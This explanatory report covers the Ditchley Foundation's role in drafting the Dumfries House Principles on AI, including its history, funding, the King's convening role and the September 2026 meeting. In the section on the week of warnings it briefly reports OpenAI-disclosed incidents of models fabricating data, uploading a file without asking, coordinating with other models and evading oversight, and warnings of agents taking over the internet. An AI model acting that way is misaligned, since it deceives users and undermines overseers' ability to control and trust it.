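# The Ditchley Foundation's role in drafting and launching the Dumfries House Principles on AI

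## What the Ditchley Foundation is and how it works

The Dumfries House Principles ("the Principles") are ten non-binding principles on how people should build and use artificial intelligence (AI). The Ditchley Foundation ("Ditchley"), a British charity that hosts private discussions of international affairs, published them on 4 December 2026. They are named after the Scottish country house where King Charles III gathered AI industry leaders that September to consider whether they could jointly champion a set of principles. Ditchley then ran the confidential talks that produced the text. According to the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), the contributors included people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, as well as from government, universities, civil society and philanthropy.

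Ditchley offers the Principles as values and limits that people can use to judge their choices about AI, and says it does not aim to prescribe a regulatory system. A company that publicly promised to follow them would be making a voluntary commitment, which no law requires and no court enforces. Helping to write the text or attending its launch is a smaller step than making that promise.

The King convened the parties by invitation, and Ditchley facilitated their discussions and the work on the text. Headlines tended to credit the King and his guests, as in ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). Constantin (2026) describes the division of labour more clearly in *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*, reporting that Ditchley organised the September meeting, developed the text with participants and published it.

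### A country house and a transatlantic purpose

Ditchley Park, the Oxfordshire mansion where the charity is based, hosted discreet Anglo-American politics before the charity existed. Ronald Tree, an Anglo-American Member of Parliament, owned the house during the Second World War. Winston Churchill spent weekends there when Chequers, the prime minister's official country house, was vulnerable. The Lydiard Archives' *Ditchley Park, Oxfordshire* lists Lend-Lease, the American programme of wartime supplies to its allies, among the results of quiet lobbying in the house.

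The philanthropist Sir David Wills bought the mansion in 1953 and founded the charity in 1958, giving it the house and a substantial endowment. The UEA Archives' *The Ditchley Foundation* quotes a brochure from about 1958 that described "a permanent centre for discussions and meetings" to further Anglo-American understanding in academic, scientific, economic and political matters. The foundation held its first conference in April 1962 and had held more than a thousand by the fiftieth anniversary. Diplomat magazine reported that the subjects gradually moved from purely transatlantic to global.

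The charity's legal objects still refer to the common benefit of British subjects and American citizens. The trustees now describe the aim more broadly, as helping to sustain "peace, freedom and order" by renewing democratic societies, states and alliances. The charity has an American affiliate dating from 1964, a Canadian one from 1981 and a German one from 2023. The American and Canadian bodies recruit participants, pay for their travel and help shape the programme.

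The Ditchley Foundation's *Our History* mentions conversations at Ditchley between black and white South Africans, and a Cold War meeting that brought together Henry Kissinger and Dean Acheson. The charity chose these examples itself, and they show more about who attended than about what changed afterwards.

### Who runs it and who pays

Ditchley is a registered charity and a company limited by guarantee, which means it has no shareholders. Its trustees, who are also the company's directors, sit on a Council of Management that meets formally three times a year. A finance committee meets six times a year, and the Foundation's director has day-to-day responsibility. The Ditchley Foundation's *Our Governance* also describes a wider body of governors, who vote at the annual general meeting and are particularly responsible for electing the Council.

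Ditchley's money comes mainly from the Wills family. Dr Catherine Wills, the founder's daughter, left Ditchley an estate that it valued at close to £75 million, including farmland, Scottish estates, art and racehorses. *The Council's Annual Report and Accounts 2023-2024* puts the invested portfolio at £55 million in March 2024. The plan was to build it to about £70 million and draw no more than 3% a year, which would provide up to £2.1 million. The charity put its annual running costs at £3.2 million, so the legacy makes Ditchley secure, but it still needs other income.

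Donations that year came to £1.047 million, about a third of income excluding the legacy. The donor list includes ten institutions, among them Deutsche Bank, General Motors, the MacArthur and Lumina foundations and the University of California, Berkeley. Microsoft is the only technology company. The list is alphabetical and gives no amounts, so it doesn't show how much Microsoft gave. Microsoft later contributed to the Principles, so one contributor had recently given money to the body that facilitated them. Ditchley describes itself as independent and not bound by the interests of any government, party or company. The accounts close in March 2024, well before the Dumfries House work, so they don't show who paid for it.

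James Arroyo, the director, came to Ditchley from the British diplomatic service, where he had worked since 1990. According to a participant list on the Institut Delors website (2018), his last Foreign Office posts were director for Europe and economic issues (2012–14) and director for data (2014–16), and an earlier job covered cyber matters. In the data post, his task was to adapt the ministry to the digital age. In a conversation on the transcript archive SayIt (2022), a speaker from Ditchley said that it had, "perhaps surprisingly to some", strong connections in Silicon Valley, and attributed them to Arroyo's background. Those connections help explain how a charity with Cold War origins could run talks among AI companies.

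### How a discussion runs

Ditchley controls its conferences first through its choice of whom to invite. A Programme Committee meets three times a year to advise on the conference programme. Staff also draw on its members to choose chairs and identify people to invite, according to the Ditchley Foundation's *Programme Committee*. Members have included diplomats, civil servants and financiers. The Ditchley Foundation's *AI and work* (2026) promised a "carefully curated" group from business, government, science and civil society for a February 2026 conference on that subject. Participants at residential events get board and lodging in exchange for their time and expertise.

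The timetable for a conference on AI and national security, held from 27 February to 1 March 2025, shows the usual pattern. Guests arrived for lunch on Thursday, then had a briefing in the library on the state of AI. Two plenary sessions followed, the first on threats and opportunities, the second on building resilient capabilities. In each, a few speakers opened, and then anyone who wanted to speak raised a nameplate. On Friday morning the participants split into three working groups, on AI infrastructure, on defence and ethics, and on the resilience of society. Each group's chair and rapporteur reported back after lunch, and the other members could add to the report. A conference rapporteur then gave an overview, including where participants had not agreed. In the early evening a wider invited audience joined by video for a briefing, and the day ended with a black-tie dinner.

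Discussions take place under the Ditchley Rule, which the Ditchley Foundation's *Artificial intelligence and national security in 2025* (2025) sets out in full. Participants speak in a personal capacity and not for any country or institution. They may use the substance of what they hear but may never tell an outsider who said it. The Rule covers talk over coffee as well as the formal sessions, and nobody records the discussions.

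The better-known Chatham House Rule, from the London policy institute of that name, also lets people use what they have heard, but its published wording forbids revealing the identity or affiliation of any speaker or other participant. Ditchley ordinarily prints a list of participants with each conference report, so outsiders can usually find out who attended, but not who argued for what.

The Ditchley Foundation's *Past Events* describes the foundation's conference reports as the director's personal reflections, to which no participant is committed. For example, the Ditchley Foundation's *Technology, society and the state* (2020), the report on a February 2020 conference, collects its proposals under the heading "Ideas, not consensus". Julie Brill, a Microsoft vice president, chaired the conference, and the guests included people from Google and Amazon. In one passage that has some bearing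 on 2026, somebody remarked that the discussion felt like a constitutional convention for a new world, and the report adds that the difficulty would be deciding which delegates could win the public's consent.

### A decade of work on AI

Ditchley says AI has been a sustained area of its work for ten years, and the record supports this reasonably well. *Ditchley in Context*, Griniute's review of the technology conferences, lists two meetings on automation as early as 1965, though these belong to a different debate. AI came up at a conference on manufacturing in December 2016. At the first conference mainly about AI, in December 2017, participants discussed how to make sure the technology serves "the open society". They expected AI to become a defining capability of state power and worried about "AI nationalism", in which countries hoard data and skills. Meetings on deterrence in 2018 and on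 machine learning and genetic engineering in 2019 covered parts of the same subject.

Ditchley held AI events more often after the release of ChatGPT. Two of its ten conferences in the 2023–24 financial year were specifically about AI, one on AI and democracy and the other on AI, work and education. In November 2024 it brought together British and American officials and technology investors. The Ditchley Foundation (2025) described this meeting as groundwork for the national security conference the following February. The conference on AI and work came a year after that. On 4–6 November 2026, while the Principles were still in preparation, Ditchley Park hosted a summit on AI and universities, covered in the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley-Lumina Summit* (2026).

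In most of this work, Ditchley treats AI as a problem for democracies and their alliances. In April 2023, for example, it worked with the US National Security Council on a discussion of controls on investment in Chinese technology. Six months later, Chinese scientists attended a very different kind of meeting at Ditchley Park.

### The October 2023 dialogue

The British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1–2 November 2023. The chair's statement said the summit aimed to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI (UK Government, 2023). Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. The month before the summit, scientists from the United States, Canada, China, Britain and elsewhere in Europe met at Ditchley Park for what became the first International Dialogue on AI Safety.

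Ditchley's own accounts slightly overstate its role in this event. According to its annual report, Ditchley convened the dialogue, and according to its 2026 announcement, it convened a "pre-discussion" in partnership with Berkeley. The Berkeley research group involved, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, named four scientists as the conveners in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023): Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; Stuart Russell of Berkeley; and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. It listed Ditchley as one of three partners. FAR.AI, a safety research non-profit and the third partner, wrote in *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) that it had organised and facilitated the event. The press contact on the Berkeley release had a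 FAR.AI address, which is consistent with that account. On this evidence, the four scientists were the conveners, FAR.AI was the facilitator, and Ditchley was a partner that supplied the house.

The dialogue also matters here because it led to a public joint statement, signed by nineteen people and written in English and Chinese. The signatories asked governments to require registration of AI models above a certain level of capability and independent audits of frontier developers. They wanted "red lines" that would require the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed them, along with all its copies. They also called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. None of the nineteen listed an affiliation with any of the six companies that Ditchley named at the 2026 launch.

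### Where the Principles depart from habit

Before the September meeting, The Next Web's *King Charles to host Huang and Hassabis at private AI summit* described what Ditchley's involvement would mean: "Small room, senior people, no communiqué." This was a fair description of how Ditchley usually works, but the article was wrong to predict that this meeting would produce no communiqué.

Ditchley kept much of its usual method for the Principles. Guests came by invitation, the talks were confidential, and the published announcement attributes no part of the text to any contributor. But the discussion had a different purpose. A director's note commits nobody and can report disagreement freely, whereas the Principles began from the question of whether people could champion something collectively, so the text had to be one its contributors could accept. Ditchley had some experience of working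 towards shared norms, including a September 2023 meeting on transatlantic principles for police access to data, but its standard conference format has no process for agreeing a text.

At an ordinary conference, confidentiality lets people speak candidly, and outsiders lose little because the report binds no one. When the result is a set of principles, outsiders have good reason to want to know which company asked for which change, and confidentiality prevents them from finding out. The convention that people attend in a personal capacity was also harder to maintain. At the launch, Ditchley identified contributors by employer and quoted George Osborne, who heads OpenAI's work with national governments, as saying "We welcome the Dumfries House Principles". It did not describe any company as having formally signed the principles.

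The 2026 text differs even more from the 2023 statement. The scientists at Ditchley Park in 2023 addressed governments and wanted compulsory measures. Ditchley's December 2015 conference on the digital economy had leaned the same way; Griniute's summary includes the idea that companies "cannot police themselves" and that governments must therefore step in. The 2026 text leaves regulation to others. The companies' presence may not explain this difference, since the purpose and the convener were also different. But these were the companies that the scientists had wanted governments to regulate, and Ditchley could not claim to have brought them together alone. Arroyo said at the launch that the gathering "would not have been possible" without the King.

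## Why the King convened the companies, and why at Dumfries House

A British king cannot make AI policy. Ministers decide what the government does, Parliament makes the law, and by convention the sovereign acts on ministers' advice. When Charles came to the throne, he undertook in *His Majesty The King's Declaration* (2022) to uphold constitutional government and to take guidance from elected parliaments.

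The speech that opens each session of Parliament shows how little political freedom the King has. Ministers write it and he reads it out, so in *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) he spoke of what "My Government" and "My Ministers" would do. In *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, Jones (2026) found plans in the speech for bills on cybersecurity, digital identity and facial recognition, but none devoted to AI.

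The King still has some influence. The Victorian journalist Walter Bagehot wrote in 1867 that a constitutional monarch has the right to be consulted, to encourage and to warn. Bagehot had in mind private dealings with ministers, but the monarch's influence is now wider. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News in December said that the monarchy can nudge business leaders as well as policymakers, and that the King can use his prestige to bring people together away from party politics. He and Queen Camilla had already done this on global warming, domestic violence and adult literacy.

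The King had also spoken about AI in a video message for the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. He praised the technology as a great leap and called for urgent joint work on its dangers, Elston reported in *King warns of urgent need to ‘combat significant risks of powerful AI’*. The King was a guest speaker at that summit, which the government hosted, but in 2026 he was the host.

### Why the companies came

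Arroyo, Ditchley's director, credited the gathering to the King's "unique convening power". Three months earlier, a royal official had similarly told Politico that the sovereign's unique ability was to "convene top level stakeholders", according to Stan (2026) in *King Charles's AI guest list, and what it is not for*. Neither speaker was disinterested, since the official worked for the King and Arroyo was thanking him. Arroyo's claim is also hard to believe if taken literally, because the British government had brought leading AI companies to Bletchley Park in 2023 without a royal invitation.

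Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI gave the Associated Press two reasons why a royal invitation might attract people. One was the glamour and prestige of coming to Buckingham Palace, and the other was Britain's position as an early pioneer of AI that is not competing with the United States and China for the lead.

The first reason needs little defence, but the second is weaker as an explanation of who came. If Britain's independence were a large part of the attraction, one might expect companies from both of the leading countries, but the six that Ditchley named are all American or American-owned. This evidence is suggestive at best, because Ditchley also mentioned "other major technology companies" without naming them.

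A third reason is probably that the King cannot regulate anyone. A minister who invites Nvidia or OpenAI to a meeting may later ask Parliament to pass a law that costs them money, so the company has to treat the meeting as part of a negotiation. The King has no such leverage, which makes his invitation easy to accept but also means he can do little if a guest goes home and changes nothing. His reach is also limited because much of the safety debate concerns American companies and their Chinese rivals, with Britain in a smaller role, as ABC News' *The king and AI* (2026) pointed out on the day of the September meeting.

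### The promise to listen

Before the meeting, the Palace official whom Stan cited said that the King would "convene, engage, listen and encourage debate" and would not offer his own views. According to The News International's *King Charles poses as 'neutral convenor' in AI leaders huddle in Scotland* (2026), an unnamed royal source told The Sunday Times that the King hoped to provide "a neutral space", as he had on the environment and water scarcity, and wanted to ask whether a set of principles would be helpful. The source said that he thought it would be difficult but worth trying.

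This is anonymous and second-hand, but it dates from four days before the meeting and agrees with Ditchley's later account of what the guests met to consider. So the King was probably already thinking about principles before the guests arrived.

In his opening remarks, the King described the development of AI as both intriguing and "deeply concerning". He asked whether the world needed sufficient means of control before it was too late, and few listeners could have doubted that he thought it did. By December, he was saying that the issue had become "even more acute", according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026).

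One can object that a monarch should stay out of this debate. The industry was openly divided that September over whether to slow down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had written that the industry might have to, and had proposed that companies and countries coordinate to do so. Jensen Huang of Nvidia had criticised the call. A king who talks about existential dangers and losing control in front of both camps helps one of them somewhat, whether or not he means to. Voters cannot remove him if they dislike his opinion, and convention makes it awkward for him to defend it in political debate. The companies also benefit, because a photograph with the King is useful to a business facing calls for regulation.

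The King stayed well away from policy. According to ABC News, he named no company or country. He asked for safety and international consensus, but did not endorse Amodei's slowdown. His presence did not stop Huang, who spoke after him, from saying that individual companies were responsible for developing their technology safely and holding back products that were not ready. The organisers had invited ministers, and Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, attended. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans "have to remain in control of this technology", which is close to what the King had said in September.

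That reply is a better defence of his constitutional position than of the word "neutral". The King took a side on whether AI needs firmer control, although he was not campaigning against his own government or siding with a political party. Huang's speech suggests that at least one important guest disagreed with him. The Palace could have kept its promise more closely by having the King welcome the guests and leave the opening remarks to Arroyo. That would have put less public pressure on the companies and given the newspapers less to report.

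### Two earlier charters

Charles had twice before backed a charter addressed to business. In January 2021, as Prince of Wales, he launched the Terra Carta, on climate and nature, which listed nearly a hundred actions for businesses to take by 2030. It came from the Sustainable Markets Initiative, a network of companies he had founded a year earlier. Chief executives of large companies joined the initiative as supporters. In November 2021 it awarded a "Terra Carta Seal" to 45 companies that it considered to have credible plans for reaching net zero emissions. The initiative also produced the Astra Carta, on the sustainable use of space, which Charles, by then King, unveiled at Buckingham Palace in June 2023.

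Both charters came from an organisation that Charles had founded, which also recruited the supporters. For AI, he left the drafting talks to Ditchley, which he had not founded. This put some distance between the King and the wording, which is sensible for a reigning monarch on a disputed subject. If a government later passes a law that conflicts with one of the ten principles, the King can say that he brought people together and that the text is theirs.

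The Terra Carta also had a seal that companies could apply for. Companies receive the seal for their plans, so it is poor evidence that their emissions later fell, but someone had to assess whether each company qualified. Ditchley announced no similar scheme when it published the Principles.

### The "Machina Carta"

Newspapers soon began calling the principles "Machina Carta", a Latin name that Ditchley had not used. Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), an explainer on a small news site, traces the name to The Times. *Machina* is Latin for machine, and the name follows the pattern of Terra Carta and Astra Carta. Like them, it alludes to Magna Carta, the charter that King John granted to rebellious barons in 1215.

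The comparison with Magna Carta fails in several ways. Most obviously, as Thesis9 notes, the charter of 1215 was a negotiated settlement with real consequences for the parties, while the Principles are closer to a code of values that companies helped to draft for themselves.

The roles are also reversed from those in Magna Carta. The barons forced a king to accept limits on his power in 1215, whereas a king with very little power invited some of the world's most powerful companies to consider limits on theirs in 2026, and they were free to decline. Magna Carta had an enforcement clause that let a committee of 25 barons seize the king's castles and lands if he broke his word. Nobody has a comparable power to seize a company's assets for breaching the Dumfries House Principles.

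Even with 25 barons to enforce it, the original Magna Carta lasted only about ten weeks before the Pope annulled it. It owes its later authority to the kings who reissued it and the parliaments that confirmed it. For the comparison to extend that far, governments would have to turn parts of the voluntary Dumfries House Principles into law.

### "Harmony" applied to AI

The King's interest in AI is connected to a philosophy he calls harmony. For decades he had campaigned on sustainable development, town planning and modern architecture, most famously when he called a proposed extension to the National Gallery a "monstrous carbuncle". His 2010 book, *Harmony*, tried to derive these causes from a single idea. Beshara Magazine's *Finding Harmony* (2026) summarises his argument that the underlying problem is that people mistakenly see themselves as separate from nature.

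A film on the same theme, *Finding Harmony: A King's Vision*, appeared on Amazon in February 2026. Its contributors include the environmentalist Tony Juniper and the climate scientist Emily Shuckburgh. The Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reported that the King wants people to see themselves as part of the natural world, like birds and trees, which is easy to forget in an air-conditioned office or on a drive to the supermarket. Amazon later contributed to the Principles, so at least one of the companies already had a connection with the King's work.

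At Dumfries House the King told his guests that harmony was relevant to AI because innovation has to be considered "within the wider systems upon which we all depend". His reasoning seems to be that people are part of a larger natural system, so a technology that helps them in the short run can still harm them by damaging that system. On this view, anyone judging AI should consider its effects on communities and the environment as well as how well it serves its users.

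The King's philosophy of harmony applies fairly directly to data centres, which need land, water and a great deal of electricity. It helps much less with the question he raised about control. Harmony may give a developer a reason to worry about a system that escapes human oversight, but it offers no method for preventing that, and no way to choose between Amodei's and Huang's views on the pace of development. The King did not claim that it did, saying he could "only pray" that his philosophy would go some way to helping his guests reconcile human needs with the new technology.

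Some of this outlook appears in the published text, which says that AI must serve the environment as well as human beings. The Ditchley Foundation calls the Principles a framework for a "human-centred" approach, while D'Cruz (2026), in *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published*, writing for The King's Foundation, adds "environmentally conscious" and says that the Principles recognise the importance of drawing on the wisdom of the natural world. The King's philosophy may have shaped the wording of the Principles, but plenty of other people in the talks could have wanted the environment mentioned, and it is impossible to tell because the drafting was confidential.

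### How Charles acquired the house

Dumfries House stands outside Cumnock, a former mining town in East Ayrshire about 30 miles from Glasgow. It is named after the 5th Earl of Dumfries rather than the town. The brothers John and Robert Adam designed it for him in the 1750s, and Thomas Chippendale, the best-known English furniture maker of the century, supplied many of its contents. Unusually, much of the original furniture is still there.

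Dumfries House nearly lost its contents in 2007. It had stopped being a family home in 1993, and its owner, the 7th Marquess of Bute, decided to sell the estate and auction the contents separately. Country Life's *Dumfries House saved for nation* gives the asking price for the core estate as £4 million. The furniture was a large part of the value, with one Chippendale bookcase alone estimated at £2 million to £4 million.

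Charles put together a group to buy everything. According to the National Heritage Memorial Fund's *Dumfries House saved*, it included the Scottish government, four charitable funders, the campaign group SAVE Britain's Heritage and his own Prince's Charities Foundation. Four years later, in *An article by HRH The Prince of Wales in The Telegraph*, Charles wrote that lorries full of Chippendale furniture were already on the way to London when the buyers had them called back in the middle of the night.

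The total came to £45 million. About £12 million was already available when Charles stepped in, and the group raised this to £25 million. The National Heritage Memorial Fund's *Dumfries House* records a grant of £7 million. Art Fund's *Dumfries House and contents* records one of £2.25 million, the largest the art charity had made. Charles's foundation borrowed the remaining £20 million. Art Fund was the formal purchaser, and passed the house and its heritage contents to a new charitable trust.

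The loan soon looked risky. The plan relied partly on building houses on nearby land at Knockroon to raise money, and the 2008 financial crisis pushed land values down. When The Times reported that Charles had "gambled the future of his charitable foundation", Clarence House (2010), his office at the time, answered that the risks were "manageable and fully covered" and that none of his charities was in danger. It also acknowledged that the land had fallen in value to £9 million, less than half of the original loan, so the newspaper's concern was reasonable. Charles later wrote in his article that the foundation had repaid well over half of the loan ahead of schedule, and it repaid the rest by 2012 with help from private and corporate fundraising.

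Charles had also acted as a convener for the purchase in 2007, at much greater expense. Each funder had to commit a definite sum, his own foundation took on the largest share of the risk, and anyone could see afterwards whether the plan had worked by checking whether the furniture had stayed in the house or gone to auction. The AI companies did not have to commit anything comparable to take part in 2026.

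### Why hold the meeting there

According to the royal household's page *Dumfries House*, the trust aimed from the beginning to open the house to visitors and to help regenerate an area with high unemployment. The estate is now the headquarters of The King's Foundation, the charity Charles founded in 1990. Dumfries House says on its website that its education centres take in 10,000 students a year and that the estate provides work for hundreds of people. Its courses cover farming, textiles, traditional crafts and hospitality.

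Dumfries House was also a practical place for a private meeting. D'Cruz notes that the house regularly holds summits and round tables, usually on nature and sustainability. The King regards it as a base for his ideas about harmony, so he could point his guests to it as an example of what he meant.

The choice of Dumfries House made it clear that this was the King's meeting, with Ditchley as facilitator. Ditchley Park is much closer to London, but a meeting there would have looked like a Ditchley conference with the King as a guest. A government building would have tied the talks to government policy, and Buckingham Palace, which the King used for the launch in December, would have suited a ceremony better than a long discussion.

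The choice made it less clear in what capacity the King was acting. D'Cruz describes him as the "Royal Founding President" of The King's Foundation, convening a summit at its headquarters, which sounds like charitable work. But the official royal website lists his opening speech beside those he gave on a state visit and at the opening of the Welsh parliament, and the launch took place in the monarch's official London residence. He was evidently acting as both the charity's president and the head of state. The distinction hardly matters for most of the charity's events, but it matters more for AI, on which governments are considering laws.

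### What the name refers to

The Ditchley Foundation says the Principles are "named after the meeting which launched this work". The name therefore refers to the September 2026 meeting, and only indirectly to the house and the earl.

The Dumfries House Principles are named after the place where the participants met, but the text took shape over the eleven weeks after the meeting. Two earlier documents on AI could lead readers to assume that it was agreed at the house. Participants in a 2017 conference at Asilomar in California voted there on what became the Asilomar AI Principles, and the governments at Bletchley Park issued the Bletchley Declaration on the first day of their summit.

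## The September meeting at Dumfries House

The King and his guests met on Thursday 17 September 2026, in a week when the heads of two leading AI companies had suggested slowing the technology down. He had not called the meeting in response to them, since Politico had reported the plans on 8 September, four days before Amodei's essay on slowing down came out. The Next Web noted that Politico relied on two people who spoke anonymously because nobody had yet announced the event.

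### A week of warnings

Amodei was responding to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had left with a warning that the company and OpenAI were gambling with human life. In the essay, Amodei wrote that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, could take over the internet unless companies spent more time on safeguards. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then warned in a social media post that progress in AI "could go very badly", and called a slowdown "well worth the cost", the Associated Press reported.

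On the Tuesday, Louise Haigh, the First Secretary and in effect the deputy prime minister, said that the British government had a "solemn duty" to reduce the risks and should listen to the people developing the technology. On the Wednesday, OpenAI disclosed six incidents in which its models had behaved in unexpected or worrying ways. The models had fabricated data, uploaded a file without asking the user, coordinated with other models and evaded oversight.

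Two of the companies due at Dumfries House had already conceded much of what the King was about to tell them, but they had not agreed to act on it. A company that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals, which is presumably why Amodei wanted companies and countries to coordinate. A private meeting of rival companies was a reasonable place to discuss that, if the right people came.

### The protest on Prestwick beach

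Also on the Tuesday, campaigners wrote "AI? Eh naw" (Scots for roughly "AI? Er, no") in huge letters on the sand at Prestwick, on the Ayrshire coast. The beach lies under the flight path to Prestwick Airport, and the campaigners wanted arriving delegates to see the message, according to Geo News' *King Charles faces bold AI backlash* (2026).

The slogan was broader than the complaint, which was evidently about data centres, the large buildings full of computers on which companies train and run AI models. Lisa Beacham, who coordinated the protest, called the scale of the developments proposed for Scotland "completely unprecedented" and a serious environmental threat. Roz Lauchlin, a campaigner from West Kilbride, farther up the coast, said the plans were moving "far too fast" and wanted a moratorium until people knew what the developments would mean for Scotland.

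Electricity was a large part of the objection. In March, a coalition of climate groups had added up the demand from all the very large data centres proposed in Scotland. Stop Climate Chaos Scotland's *First Minister Pressed for Hyperscale Data Centre Moratorium* (2026) gives a total of between 4,749 and 5,249 megawatts, compared with about 4,000 megawatts for the whole country at its winter peak. One of the largest proposals was in Ayrshire itself, at Irvine, a few miles from Prestwick. That site would need 1,000 megawatts, according to the Morning Star's *Climate campaigners demand data centre moratorium*.

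These totals come from campaigners, who assume that developers would build every proposed project and run it at full power. That is unlikely, and the City of Edinburgh Council had already rejected one of the proposals, a 213-megawatt project. But the objection doesn't depend on the totals, because the Irvine site alone would use as much as a quarter of Scotland's peak demand.

The opposition continued while Ditchley worked on the text. On 14 November thousands of people marched through Edinburgh against the data centres. Vračar (2026), in *Scotland's Data Centre Boom*, quoted the organisers as saying there were now more than 20 proposals, which together would need twice Scotland's peak electricity use. The organisers also raised concerns about energy bills, water and health, and demanded public consultations.

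Beacham praised the King's reputation as an environmentalist and hoped that he would put the campaigners' case to the technology leaders. That would have been difficult for him, because councils and ministers were still deciding whether to allow the data centres, and by speaking against them he would have been intervening in a live political dispute. In the passages of his speech that reporters quoted, he mentioned the natural world only in general terms.

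Amodei wanted AI systems to become more capable less quickly, while the beach protesters wanted companies to slow their building on Scottish land. A company could satisfy either of them without satisfying the other. For example, training its most powerful models more cautiously in a data centre at Irvine could satisfy Amodei but not the protesters.

### The date and the programme

The meeting almost certainly took place on 17 September, although some accounts give the 16th. ABC News published a photograph, dated the 17th, of the King walking to the meeting with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Late that morning, Stanciuc (2026) still referred to the speech in the future tense in *King Charles to tell AI leaders to keep the technology*. By 3:15 pm, the Associated Press' *King Charles meets artificial intelligence leaders as safety concerns swirl* (2026) was quoting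 from a transcript of it. The King therefore probably spoke around midday.

Only the outline of the programme is public. The King gave opening remarks, and Huang spoke after him. Ditchley facilitated the discussions. Reporters did not describe how these ran, so it is unclear whether Ditchley used the working groups and rapporteurs it uses at its ordinary conferences.

The opening was much less private than a normal Ditchley event. The Palace released extracts from the King's speech in advance, the royal household published the full text, and a press photographer took pictures to share with other news organisations. Guests at Ditchley can usually begin a discussion before they know how the press will cover it, but that morning's stories were about the King's warning before any guest had spoken.

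### Who was in the room

About 30 executives, policymakers and researchers took part, according to a Bloomberg figure cited in *We will not lose control of our destiny* (Stan, 2026). News reports name only a few of them.

Huang attended as chief executive of Nvidia, which designs the chips that most AI companies depend on. Hassabis attended as chair of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. He was also chief executive of Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company, and a photograph published with *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (McElroy, 2026) gives only his Isomorphic title. OpenAI sent Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer. Anthropic sent a representative whom the reports do not name.

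Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, represented the British government. O'Sullivan (2026) reports in *King warns of 'existential dangers' posed by artificial intelligence* that the Pope's adviser also attended. This was almost certainly Paolo Benanti, who advises the Vatican on AI and whom one of Politico's anonymous sources had named as a guest the week before. The reports identify no other guest from outside business and government, although O'Sullivan also mentions "civic leaders".

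The companies sent people with different levels of authority. Nvidia's chief executive, Huang, can commit his company, but OpenAI's chief financial officer, though senior, presumably does not decide when it trains or releases a model. Neither Altman nor Amodei appears among the reported guests. Huang, who had criticised the call to slow down, was the most senior executive known to have spoken at the meeting, although that week's headlines might have led readers to expect the industry's advocates of restraint to dominate it.

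The reports do not say whether the organisers invited Altman or Amodei, and both had sent colleagues, so their absence does not show reluctance. It is also unclear who was left out. The September reports do not mention Microsoft or Amazon, which Ditchley named as contributors in December, or Meta, the owner of Facebook. But some two dozen guests remain unidentified, and they could have included people from any of these companies, AI safety researchers or critics of the industry.

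Ditchley usually prints a list of participants, and doing so here would settle most of these questions. It would do little to discourage candour, because it would not reveal who said what. It would also show whether people from outside the industry were a substantial part of the meeting or a small minority, which affects how much weight to give any agreement that grew out of it.

### The question

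Before the meeting, the Palace said the aim was to "advance thinking" on principles that industry leaders, experts and wider society could champion. In a similar account from the afternoon, O'Sullivan said the delegates considered whether they could establish shared principles to guide how people use AI.

This was a modest question, and probably a well-chosen one. A company can champion a principle by speaking up for it, without accepting an inspector or a deadline, or changing a product. If the King had asked his guests what they would agree to stop doing, the companies would have had to consult their lawyers and boards, and several might have stayed away. But a "yes" to the easier question also means less, because Huang and Amodei could both champion safe development while disagreeing completely about whether to slow down.

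The organisers also had some idea of what the principles should contain. O'Sullivan describes a framework that would treat AI as a tool for upholding human dignity and helping people and the planet to flourish, and not just as a source of capability and efficiency. So the guests were discussing a proposal with a definite moral outlook, though nobody had published any wording.

### What the King said

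The King began by saying that AI was already showing an "immense capacity to improve and save life", and gave medicine as an example. But he added that its creators were now warning that it might develop "darker capacities", perhaps even to take life.

His best-known phrase, "existential dangers", refers in the speech to AI "falling into the wrong hands", so he meant people misusing it. Many readers will have taken the phrase to mean machines that escape human control, a danger he raised separately. He told the executives that people who value humanity's moral side were "anxiously seeking your reassurance that we will not lose control of our destiny", and added "or our souls".

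The two dangers call for different remedies. To prevent misuse, a company can restrict who has access to a powerful model and protect it from theft. This helps little if the model itself starts to act against its developers' wishes. In that case, the company needs ways to test and oversee the model, and perhaps more time before it builds the next one. The King asked for "sufficient means of control" without choosing between the two kinds of remedy. This was in keeping with his role, and it left the executives free to respond to whichever danger they found easier to discuss.

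He asked them to consider the "fundamental principles" that should guide AI's development, and how to build "international cooperation and consensus" on safety. The executives could work on the principles that day, but international cooperation depends largely on governments, and Narayan is the only minister the reports mention as attending.

### What the guests said

Huang answered that safety is each company's own responsibility. If a product is not safe enough, he said, "we should hold it back and keep engineering", as companies had always done.

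There is a good case for this view. A developer knows its own product best, and if responsibility belongs to the whole industry, individual companies may take it less seriously. But the argument holds only if a company can tell whether its product is safe, and OpenAI had just disclosed six cases in which its models surprised it. The argument also doesn't account for competition, since a company that holds back a product can't be sure its rivals will do the same. Huang also had a financial interest in avoiding a slowdown, which could reduce demand for Nvidia's chips.

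Friar instead called for joint work on safety, Stan reported. This was closer to what Altman had written earlier in the week. Hassabis said that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks, was only a few years away. If he was right, any principles would have to be useful very soon and apply to systems much more capable than those the guests knew.

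Huang and Friar did not necessarily contradict each other, since a company can test its own products and also share what it learns about safety. But the guests had come to discuss whether they could support something collectively, and the public evidence suggests that they did not all see safety as a collective task. Principles were one of the few things both sides could accept, because each company could agree to the same wording and decide for itself what that wording required.

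### What the meeting decided

According to Stan, the executives made no public commitment to change anything. The reports from the day mention no agreed text or list of supporters.

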